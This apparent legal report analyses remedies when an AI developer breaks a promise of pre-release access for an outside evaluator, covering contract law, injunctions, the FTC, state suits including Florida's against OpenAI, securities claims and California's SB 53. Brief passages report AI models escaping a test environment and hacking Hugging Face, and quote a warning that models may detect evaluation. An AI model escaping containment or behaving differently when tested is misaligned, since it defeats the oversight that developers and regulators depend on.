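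Courts are less willing to award damages for a lost chance in tort than in contract. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital failed to diagnose a boy's hip injury for several days. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding permanent damage, so the trial judge awarded him a quarter of his full damages, £11,500. The House of Lords reversed the award because the boy would probably have suffered the damage even with prompt treatment. Some American states compensate for lost chances of recovery, but they have mostly limited this to medical cases.

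The best precedent for the patients may be *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (California, 1970), in which a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court noted that a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, so the motel's failure had deprived the family of the evidence they needed. The court therefore made the motel prove that the missing lifeguard had not caused the deaths. Similarly, an evaluator's tests might have prevented the harm and would also have recorded what the model could do. But the motel had broken a safety statute, while the developer broke a private promise, so a court might well refuse to extend the rule.

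This kind of claim fails if the developer would have released the model unchanged even after testing, because the tests then wouldn't have saved the patients. The attack is some evidence against the developer's account, because it shows that the model had a dangerous ability for testers to find. But it doesn't show that this evaluator would have found it in 19 days, or that the developer would have acted on the discovery.

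### Can a court order the developer to keep its promise?

Since damages are so low, the evaluator may prefer a court order. A judge can order the developer to carry out the contract (specific performance) or forbid it to do something, such as releasing the model before the tests are finished (an injunction). Neither requires a financial loss. In *Beswick v Beswick* (1967), a man took over his uncle's coal business and promised to pay the uncle's widow £5 a week after the uncle's death, then stopped paying. The contract was with the uncle, whose estate lost nothing, but the House of Lords ordered the nephew to pay because a token award would have been unjust.

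Judges usually order performance only when money would not be an adequate remedy. The evaluator's weak claim to damages helps it here, because it can truthfully say that no payment would replace 19 days with an unreleased model. The argument that the model would have been released anyway is also much weaker at this stage, since nobody yet knows what the tests will find.

The evaluator would need a temporary order, because a full trial takes far longer than 19 days. American federal judges consider whether the claimant will probably win, whether it will suffer harm that money can't repair without the order, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. English judges apply a similar test but ask for less proof that the claimant will win. The evaluator could do well on the other factors, but the cost of delay would count against it. At $1 million a day, a 19-day delay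 would cost the developer $19 million.

The evaluator could have to pay that cost. English judges normally make a claimant promise to cover the defendant's losses if the temporary order turns out to be wrong, and American federal courts normally require security for the same purpose. Judges can reduce or waive these requirements, and sometimes do for groups acting in the public interest. Still, few non-profits could risk $19 million to save $60,000 of preparation.

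The evaluator could ask only for immediate access to the near-final version, leaving the release date unchanged. That order would burden the developer little, and a judge would grant it more readily than one delaying the release. It might also be all the evaluator is entitled to, if the contract doesn't say that the release must wait for the tests. The order would be precise enough to enforce if the contract specified the version, the usage limits and the safeguards. English judges dislike orders that need constant supervision, and in *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll* (1997) the House of Lords refused, partly for that reason, to make a supermarket chain keep an unprofitable shop open. Three weeks of access to a model would be much easier to supervise than the running of a shop for years.

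A court order can't do much good after the release. Lord Nicholls made the same point in *Blake* about secrets, since someone can publish them before the other side has time to reach a court, and nobody can then undo the breach. A judge could still order the developer to provide the 19 days of access late, which might let the evaluator run its tests and publish a report, but customers would already have the model. In theory, a judge could also order the developer to withdraw the model until the tests were done. But the judge in *Wrotham Park* wouldn't order the demolition of houses that people were living in, and a modern judge would be just as reluctant to switch off a product that millions of people were using, particularly if other testers had found it safe.

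The evaluator therefore has to act in the short time between learning of the breach and the release. If it knows the launch date, it can see the breach 21 days before release, when its access fails to start. But developers often keep launch dates secret and move them at short notice. An evaluator that learns the date only when its access begins, as might easily happen in the running example, has two days to find a lawyer, prepare the evidence and get before a judge.

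## Can consumer-protection authorities act on a broken testing promise?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general can act on a broken testing promise if the developer made a false statement to customers about outside testing. They don't have to show a contract or a financial loss, because they enforce a rule against misleading customers, and they can act even if the testing would not have changed the model. They can also act months after the release, whereas an evaluator has to reach a judge before it. The FTC would probably get only an order not to repeat the statement, while some states could seek penalties immediately. No American authority seems to have brought a case over a broken promise to an outside evaluator, although part of Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI comes close.

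### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a company deceives people if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about a material point, meaning one likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a customer lost money. Lawyers expect the FTC to apply the same test to AI companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

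Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so an evaluator or a customer can complain to the agency but can't sue under Section 5. Every state has a similar law that its attorney general can enforce, and most of these laws also let customers sue.

In the running example, the developer made its promise in a private agreement. If it never mentioned outside testing to customers, breaking the promise did not mislead them. But if its website says that "independent testers get three weeks with every new model before release", that express claim became false when the developer released the model after 2 days of testing.

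The most likely case is harder, because the system card might say only, and truthfully, that an independent evaluator tested the model before release. But a claim can also be implied, and readers would probably assume the evaluator had enough time to do its work. In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), Kraft had truthfully advertised that it used five ounces of milk in each cheese slice, but processing destroyed about 30% of the calcium. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the advertisements implied a slice had as much calcium as the milk, and it didn't require a consumer survey to prove the implication.

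A developer can avoid misleading readers by stating that the evaluator had two days to test the model. Google's statement to TIME that AISI had checked Gemini 2.5 might also have misled readers if the company hadn't said that AISI got the model after its release.

### Why a safe model is no defence

The most useful precedent is *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), which concerned a television commercial for Rapid Shave shaving cream. The commercial appeared to show the cream softening sandpaper so well that a razor shaved it clean, but the "sandpaper" was loose sand on plexiglass. The cream could shave real sandpaper after a long soak. The US Supreme Court held that the commercial would have been deceptive even if the cream worked exactly as shown, because viewers thought they were seeing proof. The justices compared it to falsely claiming that an independent body had vouched for a product.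 They reasoned that some buyers want a claim verified, and a seller can't deceive them about that verification even if they would have been happy with the product.

If a developer falsely advertises three weeks of outside testing, customers who chose the model because of that claim were misled, even if other testers later find the model safe.

State law can also give buyers a claim over false advertising. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), customers had bought locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that allegedly contained foreign parts or had been partly assembled abroad, though nobody said the locks were faulty. The California Supreme Court held that customers who wouldn't have bought the locks without the label had lost money and could sue. A subscriber who chose a model because of its advertised outside testing could make a similar argument, but would have to show that the testing influenced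 the choice.

Whether testing would have changed the release matters much more if an authority calls the skipped testing unfair instead of deceptive. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, an unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. If testing would have changed nothing, skipping it probably caused no such injury. An authority that can prove a false statement should therefore bring a deception case.

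### Does outside testing matter to customers?

Materiality is the hardest element to prove. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and usually presumes the same of claims about safety, but a company can rebut the presumption with evidence. A developer would say, and a survey might well support, that people choose a chatbot for its price or abilities, or because their employer pays for it, and that few of them could name an outside evaluator.

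Some tests also have little to do with the buyer's own safety. If an evaluator checks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, most of the people at risk are not customers. A promise to run such a test may still matter to buyers. The foreign screws in *Kwikset* didn't endanger buyers either, and people sometimes pay more for a product because of how a company behaves towards others.

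The developers' own words may be the best evidence that testing matters to customers. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton called rigorous testing essential to trust in AI. After signing the September 2026 accord on controls and audits, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in the labs' technology, according to The Western Journal. A company that publicises testing to win people's confidence will find it awkward to argue that they don't care about it. Showing that testing matters to business customers is probably easier still, since a hospital or a bank may ask who has tested a model before connecting it to its computers.

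### How the FTC has enforced voluntary pledges

The FTC has often treated a false claim about a voluntary programme as deception. Under the voluntary Safe Harbor programme, American companies could lawfully receive personal data from Europe if they certified to the Commerce Department each year that they would follow certain privacy principles. In January 2014 the FTC settled with 12 companies, including BitTorrent and the business behind the Denver Broncos football team, that still claimed to be certified after their certification had lapsed. The FTC pointed out that a lapse didn't necessarily mean a company had broken the principles. It brought similar cases under Safe Harbor's successor, Privacy Shield, including some against companies that had never finished joining.

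These cases support the view that a company is not excused when its false claim makes no difference to the outcome, since Europeans' data may have been just as well protected after the certificates lapsed. They were also much easier to prove than a testing case would be, because the FTC could check each company's claim against a government list, and no such list exists for outside testing.

The best-known case is Google's $22.5 million penalty in 2012. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would stop its tracking cookies, and then got around those settings. The FTC also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the Network Advertising Initiative's voluntary code. Google paid without admitting liability. The FTC could seek a penalty because Google was already under a 2011 order, which had settled a dispute over its social network Buzz. Without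 that order, Google would probably have paid nothing for the same false statements.

The 2011 order lasts 20 years and also forbids Google to misrepresent its compliance with privacy, security or "any other compliance program" that the government or anyone else sponsors. The FTC could argue that the White House AI commitments are such a program. If that argument succeeded, Google could be penalized for its first false statement about them. Google would answer that the order is about privacy and that a pledge isn't a compliance program. Judges are generally reluctant to punish a company for breaching an unclear order, so Google would have a good chance of winning.

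### Are the White House commitments enforceable this way?

Within days of the 2023 announcement, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could already enforce the promise of internal and external testing, and that it probably would enforce the commitments. The FTC can act when a company breaks a promise to consumers, whether it made the promise in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum. The firm noted that executives had publicly agreed to eight principles at the White House, and that some of their companies had then promoted the commitments on their own websites.

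Kelley Drye conceded that the companies had left themselves wiggle room with verbs such as "developing" and "prioritizing". The FTC partly avoids that problem by considering the overall impression on an ordinary consumer, not how a contracts lawyer would read each word. An ordinary reader of the commitment to "external red-teaming" would expect outsiders to test the model. But that reader wouldn't know whether to expect two days of testing or 21, so the developer in the running example could say that it had kept its White House commitment.

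Another difficulty is that a statement about the future, such as "We plan to give outside testers early access," is true if the company has that plan at the time, even if it later changes its mind. In privacy cases the FTC has treated a broken promise as deception without proving that the company meant to break it from the start, because customers kept relying on the promise. A developer can weaken that argument by publicly withdrawing its policy before the release.

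A promise to a government may also never reach customers, and a developer that breaks a confidential agreement with CAISI hasn't misled buyers who never heard of it. The FTC mostly polices commercial statements. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, notes that when the FTC banned certain impersonations in 2024, it excluded misrepresentations "not material to a commercial transaction", such as political ones. A developer could argue that a summit declaration is closer to politics than to advertising.

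That argument failed in a comparable state case, *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which a Californian accused Nike of lying about conditions in its suppliers' factories, partly in press releases and letters to university officials. The California Supreme Court held that these statements could be commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to keep its customers. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, before any trial on whether the claims were false. California has since tightened the rules on who can bring such suits, but its attorney general still can.

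The 2026 accord is easier to present as a message to buyers, because its signatories said that companies should develop their technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the signatories as committing to audits and third-party evaluations, and if lawyers read the accord that way, consumers probably would too. But the evaluations cover the companies' controls, so the accord doesn't help an evaluator that was never given a model to test.

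The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) fits this situation better. Under the directive, a company can mislead consumers by saying that it follows a code of conduct and then breaking one of the code's commitments. The commitment must be firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and the breach must be likely to affect a purchase. A commitment to "21 days with every new model" would be firm and verifiable enough, but the Seoul wording, "as appropriate", would not.

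### What the FTC can order

The FTC can demand documents and testimony during an investigation. Most cases end in a settlement called a consent order, in which the company usually neither admits nor denies the allegations. The order bars the company from making the same kind of false claim again, normally for 20 years. FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, as ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports, but usually only after a company has broken an order or a specific FTC rule.

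For decades the FTC could also ask federal judges to make companies repay what they had gained by deception. The US Supreme Court ended that in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), holding unanimously that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency seek injunctions, doesn't let it recover money. A lower court in that case had ordered Scott Tucker and his payday-loan companies to pay $1.27 billion.

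The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19, but that route is slower. In a case like this one, the FTC would first have to win a final order in its own proceedings, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An outright lie about three weeks of testing might qualify, but a vague sentence in a system card probably wouldn't. Customers here got the same model they would have got anyway, so a judge might find that they are owed little.

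Companies still sometimes agree to pay in a settlement. According to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), accessiBe paid $1 million in 2025 over its claims that its AI tools could make websites meet accessibility guidelines. Workado, which had advertised the accuracy of its AI-detection software, paid nothing but was required to have evidence for such claims in future.

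Breaking an order is more expensive. The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation in 2025, and each day a company keeps disobeying an order can count as a separate violation. If a developer under an order left a false testing claim online for 100 days, the maximum would be about $5.3 million.

An order can also create new duties. The 2011 order made Google set up a privacy programme and pay for independent assessments of it for 20 years. The FTC could similarly require a developer that had lied about outside testing to have an outsider check its testing claims. This would probably benefit the public more than a fine, because it would turn part of a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The FTC would still need to connect the requirement to the original deception, and it is unlikely to require a full 21 days of testing for every model.

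### Is the FTC likely to act?

Under its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC has become more lenient with AI companies. In December 2025 it cancelled its own order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, partly on the grounds that the order "unduly burdens" innovation. Skadden describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC has largely stopped pursuing companies over what their AI can do but still pursues false claims about it. Holland & Knight described the same split in August 2026. A false statement about testing is closer to the cases the FTC still brings, although it concerns what the developer did, not what the product can do.

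The FTC has also proposed a broad view of implied claims. On 1 July 2026 it published a draft policy statement on AI companies that deliberately steer their systems away from accurate answers. According to Steptoe, the FTC believes companies have "explicitly and implicitly" told consumers that their systems give the best answers reasonably achievable. A company that trains a model to serve other aims may therefore be deceiving its users unless it clearly says so, and boilerplate disclaimers are unlikely to be enough.

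If selling a chatbot implies a promise about accuracy, as the FTC's draft statement on AI bias argues, then advertising "independent safety testing" must imply something about how thorough the tests were. But the FTC wrote the draft largely to oppose state laws and what it considers ideological bias, and it may not want to apply the same reasoning to testing. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) calls the FTC's theory "fairly aggressive", and a court might reject it.

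On 30 September an FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, which cites a person familiar with the inquiry, reports that the FTC will examine whether the companies broke the laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and will probably look at harm from AI systems that escaped their developers' control. The FTC plans to send formal demands for information and to question top executives. None of the reports mentions broken testing promises, and Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that the FTC hasn't said whether it has found any violations.

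The FTC also expects to examine METR, according to a Reuters report cited in NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. It is unclear whether METR is a suspect or a source of information. If the FTC only wants information, its inquiry could give METR a legal reason to disclose when its access to each model began. A private confidentiality clause generally can't block a valid government demand, and a developer would find it harder to blame an evaluator for answering one.

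### Florida's suit and the other states

State penalties can be much larger than anything the FTC could win in a first case. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, without an earlier order, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. In the running example, if 2,000 Floridians subscribed after reading a false statement about the 21 days, and a judge counted each of them as a violation, the maximum would be $20 million. Judges can award far less. But Meta faced a $375 million penalty after a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations, at up to $5,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

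Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Most of the suit concerns harm to children, violence and ChatGPT's mistakes, but the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also accuses OpenAI of "falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing". In its main example, GPT-4o, Florida alleges that in 2024 OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a Google release, replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. One employee recalled that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

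The closest Florida's complaint comes to alleging a broken testing promise is its discussion of OpenAI's safety framework, which Florida says required extensive evaluation by experts and "third-party auditors for high-risk systems". The complaint doesn't allege that OpenAI promised a particular evaluator access and then withheld it. OpenAI could reply that it rated GPT-4o medium risk and its system card describes more than 100 outside red-teamers. Florida's stronger argument is that a company gives a false impression if it talks publicly about careful testing and then rushes the tests.

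Florida law defines deception as something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer "to the consumer's detriment". OpenAI might argue that nobody suffered a detriment if more testing would have led to the same release. But Florida courts haven't required each customer to prove reliance on the false statement. A customer who picks one product over another because of a lie has arguably suffered a detriment already. Florida also blames GPT-4o for deaths, so it doesn't accept that more testing would have changed nothing.

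Other states have been more cautious. A group of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June, but none had sued by late August. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, including Uthmeier, wrote to Altman after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They said OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection laws and told it to preserve its records, including those on how it keeps its evaluations safe. The letter concerns containment, not outside testing. The attorneys general even asked OpenAI to stop running internal tests of advanced hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly.

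OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court in July, arguing that part of it depended on a federal children's privacy law. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Bloomberg Law, cited in La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*, describes the request as a third-party safety review before new models come out. The state also wants to stop OpenAI from marketing ChatGPT as "safe, accurate, or reliable" (Blaze Media, 2026, *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'*).

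The marketing ban is a broad version of a usual remedy for deception. The outside review is much more ambitious, because it would let a third party hold back a model, and none of the public testing promises gives a third party that power. Florida will have to persuade a judge that misleading statements and harm to its residents justify the review. An order to stop making the statements would be much easier to win.

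## Can investors, or the officials who supervise a developer's charter, act on it?

Investors can sue a developer that misled them about outside testing, even if the model turned out to be safe. They need to show that the share price fell when the truth came out. State attorneys general can also act against a developer that began as a charity. OpenAI is the only leading developer that did, and none of the conditions two attorneys general set for it in 2025 concerns outside evaluators.

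### What an investor has to prove

Most American securities-fraud claims rely on Rule 10b-5, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule forbids "any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling a security. It also forbids leaving out a fact needed to keep a statement from being misleading. Both the SEC and private investors can sue under the rule (DLA Piper, 2026). Private plaintiffs must have bought or sold the security, which rules out the evaluator and the public.

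Suppose the developer in the running example is publicly traded. In March it states in its annual report that "outside testers get three weeks with every new model before release". In June it releases the new model after 2 days of outside testing. In August it repeats the sentence in a quarterly report. A newspaper reveals in October that the testers had only 2 days, and the shares drop from $100 to $96 on a day when the whole market falls by 1%.

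An investor must first show that the company made a false statement. Judges ask whether the statement was false when the company made it, so the March sentence can't support a claim if the developer had kept its promise until then. The August sentence was false, so only investors who bought between August and October have a claim.

The statement must also matter to a reasonable investor. There is decent evidence that investors care, although the developer would say that 19 days of testing are trivial to a company of its size. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst told investors to look for disclosures about testing in Anthropic's prospectus and called safety central to its brand.

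Proving intent is harder. The investor must show that the executives knew the sentence was false or were reckless about it. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that the facts alleged must suggest fraud at least as strongly as they suggest an innocent explanation. A finance director who signed the August report may never have heard of the evaluator. Investors must also allege these facts before they can demand the developer's documents, because a 1995 statute generally delays such demands until a judge decides that the case can proceed. Testing arrangements are so secret that investors would probably need a leak or a whistleblower.

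Reliance is easier to show because the US Supreme Court, in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), let judges presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects what the company has said in public. An investor who never opened the August report can therefore claim to have relied on it through the price. The developer can rebut the presumption by proving that the statement never affected the price.

Finally, the investor must have lost money because of the falsehood. The US Supreme Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) that paying too much isn't enough, so the price usually has to fall when the truth emerges. A newspaper story like the one in the running example would count as the truth emerging. The D&O Diary (2026) describes a suit against Oracle in which shareholders say that the price fell after the press reported that a lender had backed out. In the running example, $1 of the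 $4 fall came from the wider market, which leaves a loss of $3 a share. If investors had bought 20 million shares since August and still held them, their claim would be worth $60 million, compared with the $60,000 that the evaluator wasted on preparation.

### Does it matter that the release would have been the same?

The unchanged release date doesn't defeat this claim, because the investors' loss is the difference between what they paid and what they would have paid if they had known the truth.

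In 2018 Google discovered that a software flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside app developers for about three years. It fixed the flaw, found no evidence that anyone had misused the data, and did not disclose the problem. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. Alphabet's shares fell when the Wall Street Journal reported the flaw, and investors sued. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit let their main claims go ahead, reasoning that the flaw could still matter after it was fixed because Google's business depends on users' trust. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case.

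A developer that skipped its outside tests and then released a safe model is in much the same position. But the model's safety may reduce what the developer owes. If the October story also reported that other testers had found nothing wrong, the shares might hardly move, and investors would then have no loss to claim. The 1995 statute also limits damages to the gap between the purchase price and the average price over the 90 days after the truth comes out. If the shares recovered to an average of $99, an investor who paid $100 could claim at most $1 a share, and the $60 million would shrink to $20 million.

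The SEC doesn't need to prove that investors relied on a misleading statement or lost money, so it could act even if the share price never moved. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 over claims that they used AI in ways they didn't. According to Cooley (2026), a newer SEC unit is examining whether companies describe their AI accurately.

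### Vague assurances and silence

A developer's best defence is usually that it never said anything definite. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued after the company's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned for breaking the ethics code he had publicly championed. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because an ethics code sets out how people should behave and doesn't assure investors that everyone does.

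Two years later a federal appeals court in New York reached a similar result in *Singh v. Cigna*. Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Officials then found serious failures and barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers, and its shares fell. The judges thought the statements too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. An investor's claim based on a statement like "We are committed to rigorous external testing" would probably fail for the same reason.

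Courts have been tougher on companies that gave investors facts to check. After an explosion killed 29 men at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders alleged that Massey had used false figures to boast of better accident rates than the industry's. A federal judge let the suit proceed, and it settled for $265 million. A promise of "three weeks with every new model" is closer to an accident rate than to an ethics code because it can be checked. A suit over a specific statement can still fail if the company has explained what the statement means. Investors sued over statements by General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise that their cars were "fully driverless", and lost because the companies had consistently disclosed that remote operators could step in (Alston & Bird, 2025).

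A developer can also say nothing about outside testing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), a company that stored fuel oil hadn't told investors that coming international limits on sulphur threatened its business. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that silence alone can't support a private claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A listed developer that never mentions outside evaluators is therefore fairly safe from such a claim, but one that advertises an "independent evaluation" without saying that it lasted 2 days risks one.

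| What the developer tells investors | When it would be misleading | How strong the claim is |
|---|---|---|
| "Outside testers get three weeks with every new model" | If any model had already gone out with less | Strong, with proof of intent |
| "We plan to give outside testers three weeks" | If the developer had no such plan at the time | Weak |
| "Outside testers may not always have enough time" | If that had already happened | Fair, after the Alphabet case |
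| "We are committed to rigorous testing" | Almost never | Very weak |
| Nothing about outside testing | Never, by itself | None |

### What has Anthropic told investors?

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Investors who bought in the offering have an easier claim under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 than under Rule 10b-5. They can sue the company over a false statement of material fact in the prospectus without proving intent, and usually without proving reliance. Section 11 damages can't exceed the $83 offer price minus what the shares are worth or sold for. By early December the shares traded well above $83, so buyers who still held them had no damages to recover.

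The passages on testing that journalists have quoted from the filing are warnings about Anthropic's own tests. Wang and Soni (2026), who read a draft, report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic says models may realise they are being evaluated, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The public version adds that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). The Greek news site Newsbeast, citing Politico, reports that the company commits to keep checking models before release but can't guarantee that its measures will succeed.

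The closest Anthropic's S-1 comes to a promise about outside evaluators concerns embedded assessors, who work for an outside evaluator but inside the developer, with access agreed in advance. METR already has such staff at Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by thezvi, concludes that embedding these assessors is the only step in Anthropic's plan for pacing AI development that it will take before the whole industry joins in. This is a statement about the future, so if Anthropic later removed the assessors, investors would have to show that it never intended to keep them.

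Anthropic's other documents are even less useful to investors. The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's safety framework, describes itself as "our voluntary framework" and a "living document". In a separate list of safety measures, Anthropic writes that "before releasing new models, we conduct thorough testing". That describes a practice without naming testers or a number of days, and after *Cigna* a judge would probably call it too vague. The Mythos 5.1 episode wouldn't make it false either. Even a statement that government bodies test new models would still have been true, because American testers reportedly had Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

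No one seems to have brought a securities suit yet over an AI developer's statements about outside testing, though securities suits about AI in general are common. DLA Piper's *AI-related securities class action filings are on the rise* (2025) counted 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 by mid-September, and Charles River Associates' *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) reported in July that the number was still growing. Cooley sorts these suits into claims that a company overstated its AI's abilities, claims that a product performed badly, and ordinary fraud claims in an AI setting, which is where a suit over testing would fall. The lack of such a suit is not very surprising, since several leading developers were privately owned until recently. Rule 10b-5 covers private companies too, but without a market price each investor has to prove reliance individually.

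### The conditions on OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit and operates in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it as they do other charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries. For OpenAI these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

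In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, agreed not to object, subject to conditions. The non-profit keeps control of the company and appoints its directors. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The non-profit also keeps a safety and security committee, which can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

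None of the conditions gives an outside evaluator any access. California's agreement requires OpenAI to give 21 days' notice only before certain corporate changes, such as a change of control or moving its headquarters out of the state. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, so officials could at least ask who had tested the latest model.

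California could enforce its conditions in court. Its agreement with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025) is called a memorandum of understanding, like the British ones, but it is written as a contract. The signatories declare that they can bind their parties, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. In return for OpenAI's commitments, Bonta promised not to object. Jennings's announcement doesn't name a court or a penalty, but as the beneficiaries' representative she could presumably sue in Delaware.

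Either of them would need to show that breaking the testing promise also breached the conditions. If the safety committee had required 21 days of outside testing and the company released the model after 2, the company would have overridden the committee. The attorney general could act on that even if the model was safe, because the condition protects the committee's authority over releases. A judge might order the company to obey the committee in future but would have little reason to award money, because the charity would have lost nothing. If the committee had accepted 2 days, the company would not have breached any condition.

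### Musk v. OpenAI

The main attempt to hold a developer to its founding promises came from a donor, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars. He sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a non-profit into a business.

After a three-week trial, a jury in Oakland, California, rejected both claims on 18 May 2026 because Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring them, Fortune (2026) reports. The jurors took less than two hours and did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

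*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, by commentators at the University of Western Australia, points out that the verdict is about timing, not purpose. Nobody has therefore decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promises, or whether a donor could enforce them. A claim over testing would be weaker than Musk's in any case, because OpenAI's founders promised to benefit humanity, and a company can plausibly say it is doing that without giving a particular evaluator three weeks of access.

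An evaluator that stays quiet about a breach to protect its access to the next model may lose its right to sue after a few years. An attorney general has more time, because California law allows ten years for suits to enforce a charitable trust.

Developers that were never charities don't answer to these officials in the same way. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law lets its shareholders sue if directors fail to balance profit against the company's public purpose. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million worth is about 24,000 shares, which many investment funds could easily hold. But the directors win if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. Releasing a safe model on schedule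 after two days of outside testing would almost certainly meet that standard.

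## Do the new AI laws make developers keep their testing promises?

No American state makes developers let outsiders test a model before release. But California now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a testing promise becomes a legal duty once a developer includes it in its framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that aren't fully in force yet. In the EU, companies that sign a code agree to use outside evaluators, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide sales. Under all of these laws, the fact that a model is safe may reduce the penalty but isn't a complete defence.

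### How a promise becomes binding in California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people.

SB 53 doesn't require these companies to let anyone test a model. Each must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, one of which is "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". A developer could probably comply by writing that it uses outside evaluators whenever its managers think they would help.

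However, the developer must "implement" and "comply with" whatever it writes. If the framework gives outside evaluators 21 days with every new model, a developer that gives them only 2 days breaks the law. The state doesn't need to show that anyone signed a contract, gave something in return or read the framework. SB 53 covers the private promise in the running example only if the developer repeats it in its framework.

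When the developer deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that didn't involve any can say so. But if the developer in the running example writes only that an independent evaluator tested the model, California could object that this omits the extent of the testing, which lasted 2 days. SB 53 doesn't define "extent", so a judge might disagree.

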